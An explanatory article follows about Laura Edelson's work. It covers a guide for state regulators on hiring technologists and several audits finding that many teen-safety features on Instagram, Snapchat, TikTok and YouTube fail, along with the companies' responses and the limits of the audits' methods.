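In July 2025 Edelson and three other former federal technologists published *Working with Technologists*, a short guide for state attorneys general and regulators, through Georgetown Law. Her co-authors were Meyer, former chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; Stephanie Nguyen, who had held the same post at the FTC; and Jonathan Mayer, the Justice Department's former chief science and technology adviser and chief AI officer. Meyer's comments that autumn help explain why they wrote for the states. She said that the Trump administration had repeatedly fired and reinstated the bureau's technologists, while perhaps 20 state attorneys general now had some technical staff.

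The main recommendation is to bring technologists in early and treat them as members of the case team. Nguyen and colleagues want technologists to attend regular meetings, so they can follow the legal theory as it changes, and want some to serve in an agency's leadership. Georgetown Law offers a template that agencies can copy and adapt. It lists tasks for each stage of a case, some of which are in the table.

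| Stage | What a technologist can do |
|---|---|
| Before an investigation | Check whether a reported practice is technically plausible and in use |
| Discovery (obtaining evidence) | Name the logs, databases or source code to request, and flag requests that are too vague or too broad |
| Investigation | Test the product and look for gaps in the company's answers |
| Litigation | Draft the technical parts of court filings and find contradictions to raise in cross-examination |
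| Settlement | Turn vague goals such as "improve transparency" into specific commitments, and design ways to monitor them |

The gaps Edelson had found in Facebook's Ad Library are a good argument for the last row.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that agencies with no technologists borrow them from a state's digital service team, ask U.S. Digital Response volunteers for help with a project, or contact university researchers. This is sensible for a single question but fits less well with their advice to keep a technologist on the case throughout, which requires paying a salary. Meyer told Sherman that in many states one person leads all the work on consumer protection and privacy.

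Both women argued that technologists pay for themselves, and Edelson said she had saved the government a lot of money compared with her pay, but she gave no figures. The guide also draws on its authors' experience and doesn't compare cases with and without technologists, so the argument for hiring them rests mostly on examples. Some of these are persuasive. Meyer once worked on a case in which the fine depended on how many people had seen a web page, and the lawyers were sure that nobody could know. She opened the browser's developer tools and showed them the code the company was using to count visits.

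The template also lists work that technologists mostly don't do, such as buying computers and fixing routine faults. Meyer said that the first technical person in an office often gets asked about the printer. Yet Edelson's main project at the Antitrust Division was a plan for its computer systems. The distinction seems to be between deciding what an agency needs for its investigations, which she did, and running the systems day to day. Agencies can move items between the two lists, and an agency with only one technologist may struggle to keep the two kinds of work separate.

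Edelson also acknowledged in the interview that reading source code only sometimes answers a legal question directly. If the answer lies inside a machine-learning model, someone has to test how the model behaves under a range of conditions. For a factual question about a technological system, she said, the data "almost certainly exists", and "the question is just, can you get it?" That is fair for code and system logs, but less so for what a company's managers intended, which may never have been logged. Getting the data depends on the agency's legal powers and on how hard its lawyers press for it, which a technologist can support but not replace.

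Edelson also had to learn how to make correct technical advice clear to lawyers. She said computer scientists interrupt one another whenever they don't follow, but at first the lawyers she worked with often stayed quiet, as if the fault were theirs. She learned to pause and ask them what they had heard. She also stopped explaining how a whole system worked, and instead began with the one idea the lawyers needed and worked backwards.

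Edelson advised regulators not to wait until they feel ready to deal with AI. She said they had decided to see how the early social web would turn out, and that "went very badly". If they wait another ten years with AI, she expects harmful and possibly illegal practices to become entrenched. She suggested that a regulator that can't yet hire anyone could start by calling its state university.

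## Research and teaching at Northeastern University

Edelson joined Northeastern's Khoury College of Computer Sciences as an assistant professor in 2023. According to her Northeastern biography, she teaches "The Law, Ethics, and Policy of Data and Digital Technologies" because she wants future engineers to consider the ethics of what they build and to contribute their expertise to policy debates. For the same reasons, she sits on the Council on Responsible Social Media, a cross-party group that the reform organisation Issue One convened.

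Cybersecurity for Democracy is now a project of NYU's Center for Cybersecurity and Northeastern's Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute, according to its *About* page. The group lists the Democracy Fund and the Media Democracy Fund as its funders and takes no money from platforms. Two of its staff used to work for Facebook. Yaël Eisenstat, the director of policy, was head of elections integrity for political ads there. Arturo Béjar led the company's engineering on security, safety and customer support from 2009 to 2015, and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram. He later spoke out about what he saw as the company's wilful disregard of harm to teenagers.

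Edelson has continued to study advertising. *Characterizing the Usability and Usefulness of U.S. Ad Transparency Systems* (2025), which she wrote with eight others, examines how well platforms' tools for understanding ads serve the people who use them. A 2026 paper she co-wrote examines the privacy risks of targeted interactive ads on social media. Outside advertising, she and Jessica Batke published an investigation of Chinese internet censorship with ChinaFile in 2025. The same year, she, McCoy and Frances Haugen, who had leaked internal Facebook documents in 2021, published a survey of how platforms design the algorithms that determine what appears in a feed.

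Since 2025, much of Edelson's public work has been about children. She and her colleagues have examined whether the features that platforms advertise as protecting young users work as promised. Her earlier audits of Facebook similarly compared the company's promises about political ads with its actions.

### Instagram's Teen Accounts

In September 2024 Meta announced that it would automatically move teenagers on Instagram to "Teen Accounts". The accounts are private by default, limit who can message the user and filter sensitive content more strictly. They also mute notifications overnight and show a reminder to leave the app after an hour's use each day. Children under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

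A year later, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (Fairplay, 2025) reported that most of Instagram's safety features for teenagers did not work. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, credited the research to Béjar, academics at NYU and Northeastern, and child-safety groups in Britain and the United States. Béjar ran the first tests in March 2025, and Cybersecurity for Democracy tested the features with him in June and July. The group called this second round independent, but Béjar was involved in both, so it was not an outside replication.

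The researchers started from a page on which Meta listed 53 safety tools and features. The page was a list of press releases, and some of the tools no longer existed. The team tested 47 of the 53, leaving out four that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons.

For each feature, the team wrote a scenario that should trigger it and acted it out with test accounts on iPhones. Some accounts belonged to invented teenagers, and others to a supervising parent or to an adult or teenager with bad intentions. The teenagers' accounts kept every default setting, as they might if a parent had just handed over a new phone. The team tested them straight after creating them and again two weeks later, and recorded the screen throughout.

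| Rating | Meaning | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes | 30 | 64% |
| Yellow | Worked, but with serious limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Green | Worked as described | 8 | 17% |

Nine of the 30 features rated red never appeared during testing, and Meta seems to have discontinued them. Meta can fairly be criticised for still listing them, but they don't help a parent judge how well the existing tools work. Without them, 21 of 38 features failed, or 55 percent. The standard for green was also strict, since a tool that worked could be rated yellow just because users had to find it and turn it on.

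The most serious failure concerned messages from strangers. Meta had said that adults could not message teenagers who did not follow them, but in March 2025 the testers' adult account could. Meta seems to have fixed this before the summer tests, but the testers saw no sign that it had blocked or deleted the conversations already under way. Instagram also encouraged teenagers to follow adults they did not know, which allowed those adults to message them. A filter for offensive words let through an abusive message between two teen accounts without a warning.

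Meta said that the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to The Independent. The report's rhetoric is somewhat open to this criticism. Its introduction states that "children are not safe on Instagram", but its methods section says that the tests did not measure how often teenagers come to harm. Ian Russell and Maurine Molak, who each lost a child and have campaigned on the subject, wrote the foreword. The report also calls for the Kids Online Safety Act, an American bill that would give platforms a duty of care towards minors. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write that section and has a policy of not endorsing legislation. None of this changes the test results, which Meta could have addressed feature by feature.

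The audit soon reached Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) included it among the documents for a hearing on 2 December.

### Four platforms and 86 features

That month, the researchers began a larger audit of Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They published it on 29 June 2026 as *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Lexie Matsumoto, a doctoral student at NYU, wrote it with Béjar, A. Arar, McCoy and Edelson.

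The report came out under a new name, the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of NYU and Northeastern. NYU Tandon's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* places it within the Center for Cybersecurity, which also houses Cybersecurity for Democracy at NYU. Four of the report's five authors are on Cybersecurity for Democracy's staff list or direct the group. The new centre looks more like a second project by largely the same people than a replacement for the older group, since a podcast page from October 2026 still calls Edelson co-director of Cybersecurity for Democracy.

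The Heat Initiative, a nonprofit, supported the audit, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* names it as a co-publisher. Snap's *Our response to The Heat Initiative/ParentsTogether Action Report* (2026), which answers a different report from the same day, describes the group as an advocacy organisation whose stated mission includes "catalysing" lawsuits against technology companies.

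The researchers counted a feature as a success only if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically find and use it. They tested ordinary use by a child, attempts by a teenager to get around the feature, and attempts by an adult to reach a child. They did not test parental controls.

Only 35 of the 86 features passed. The failure rates in the table come from Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, and the number of failures is calculated from those rates.

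| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| All four | 86 | 51 | 59% |

(A chart in Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, but its figures add up to 50, not 51.)

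Instagram's failure rate is close to the previous year's 64 percent, but the two audits differed too much for this to be good evidence of whether the app improved. The first covered 47 items, including discontinued ones, and used a three-level scale, while the second sorted 29 items into successes and failures.

Of the 51 failures, 34 were "broken", meaning the feature did not do its job or a teenager could easily get around it. Twelve of these were also "buried" so deep in the settings that a child was unlikely to find them. Another eight worked but were buried, and nine were "missing", because the researchers could not trigger them. So exactly half of the features, 43 of 86, did not work as described. Duffy's statement that more than half "don't work as advertised" is slightly too strong, because it includes the eight that worked but were hard to find.

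The researchers also sorted the tools by the type of risk they addressed. Every tool for regulating how children treat one another, such as bullying detection, failed on all four platforms. About a third of the tools against compulsive use succeeded.

### What counts as broken

Duffy reported detailed replies from the companies, several of which concerned what a safety feature is supposed to do. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all show young users prompts to take a break, which users can dismiss. The researchers counted this as a failure by design. Meta and YouTube answered that the prompts worked as intended, and that children could not dismiss time limits their parents had set. Both sides can be right, because a prompt can work as intended and still be weak protection against an app that is hard to put down.

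Meta and the researchers had a similar disagreement over Instagram's messages. In the 2026 tests, Instagram stopped adults from starting conversations with children who did not follow them, but a child could message an adult first, and the adult could then reply freely. Meta said that a teenager who writes to an adult wants to connect. The researchers considered the protection compromised because Instagram showed no warning. Engadget first reported that the feature failed to prevent contact, then removed the passage because the feature was working as Meta intended.

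The researchers went through hundreds of company announcements, which are often too vague to settle such arguments. Matsumoto told The New York Times that companies write things like "We make it difficult" without describing the measures they mean (The Star republished the story as *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds*). This makes the first criterion partly a matter of interpretation.

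Other failures are harder to excuse. Snapchat had announced protections to help prevent strangers from finding younger users' profiles. The researchers' adult account found a child's account by searching for its username and sent it messages, which the child could read without any warning after accepting the friend request. Snap, which owns Snapchat, objected that the researchers had deliberately bypassed its protections and did not behave like typical users. But an adult who preys on children isn't a typical user either, and searching for a username is simple. The Times got the same result nearly a month after the researchers had reported the problem to Snap.

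When a teenager's account was used to search for material on eating disorders, TikTok suggested more searches, including "how to pretend to eat your food". A TikTok spokesperson said that teen accounts had more than 50 safety settings on by default and that an internal review had confirmed they worked as intended. The company also offered to help the researchers understand the app. Yet when the Times tested TikTok in late June, after the researchers had contacted the company, the harmful search suggestions were gone, so TikTok had apparently found something to fix. After a few searches about dieting, the reporter's page of suggested content still filled up with images glorifying extreme thinness.

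YouTube replied that 84 percent of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence in their child's safety. This doesn't answer the audit, which left out parental controls, and parents' confidence isn't evidence that a feature works. The researchers had also marked down YouTube's screen directing young users to help, because a child could close it and carry on. YouTube had a better answer to this criticism, saying that teenagers who closed the screen would still see only content rated safe for their age.

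Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said it mostly misrepresented features or gave no evidence that they were broken. Meta's objections were most persuasive on the "missing" features. The researchers had posted bullying comments between two teen accounts to trigger a prompt that asks users to reconsider, but it never appeared. Instagram said the prompt isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. Meta also suggested that the testers saw no warnings on sensitive posts because their feeds may have contained none. The tests may therefore have failed to trigger some features that did exist. But even if all nine missing features worked, 42 of the 86 features would still have failed.

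Most of the successful features worked without a child having to find them or switch them on. Instagram makes new teen accounts private. TikTok sends anyone who signs up as under 13 to a view-only version without search or messaging, and stops them from trying again on the same device with a false birthdate. This depends on children giving their real age the first time. YouTube's search restrictions also passed. Edelson told Northeastern University that "making safety the default" works very well, as does removing a risky service for the youngest users instead of trying to restrict it.

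### What test accounts cannot measure

Fairplay compares this kind of testing to crash-testing a car. One well-documented test can show that an adult is able to message a child whom the app claims to protect, but not how many adults do so. A few test accounts also cannot show what teenagers usually see, because feeds depend on what each user has watched and whom they follow. The audits measure the share of features that fail, not the share of children who come to harm. Both audits count every feature equally, although a single broken messaging restriction could matter more than ten hard-to-find settings.

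Researchers need surveys of users or data from the platforms to find out how common harm is. Fairplay pointed to a survey Meta had run on users' bad experiences and asked the company to publish a full analysis, including the questions and anonymised data. Fairplay reports that Meta estimated that under 1 percent of users report harmful experiences and that 2 percent of those who report them get help. Together, these estimates would mean that at most two in 10,000 people with a harmful experience get help from Instagram.

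Edelson has been concerned with access to platform data since her first work on the Ad Library, and she contributed to "Better Access", a set of proposals for opening such data to researchers. Her group, Cybersecurity for Democracy, says it spent a year and a half working with TikTok's interface for researchers and released free software to help others use it. The group also says its research informed the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, which gives researchers a way to request data.

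Even a limited public archive can be useful. On 28 August, the group searched Meta's Ad Library for American ads that linked to the messaging app Telegram and read the most recent ones. It judged that 64 percent appeared to break Meta's rules, and some promoted illegal activity. The sample covered only one day and one suspicious type of ad, so the result can't be generalized to all of Meta's ads. Based on it, the group suggested that Meta have a person check such ads before they run, which would be inexpensive.

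Courts may now change the platforms faster than researchers can. By the time of the 2026 audit, Meta and YouTube had lost a case over addicting and harming young people, and all four companies faced thousands of similar lawsuits, which they disputed. Cybersecurity for Democracy joined legal and social media experts in submitting a brief arguing that Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, should not protect Meta in a large group of these lawsuits about the design of its products.

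Meta settled some lawsuits in August 2026 and agreed to make changes. In *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*, a podcast episode from that October, Edelson doubted that all of the changes would reduce harm. She also discussed why moderation filters fail to block harmful posts before young users see them. She advised that children give their real age when they open an account, even though the protections for teenagers don't fully work. She argued that without more transparency and independent research, nobody will understand why social media harms some young people and not others.
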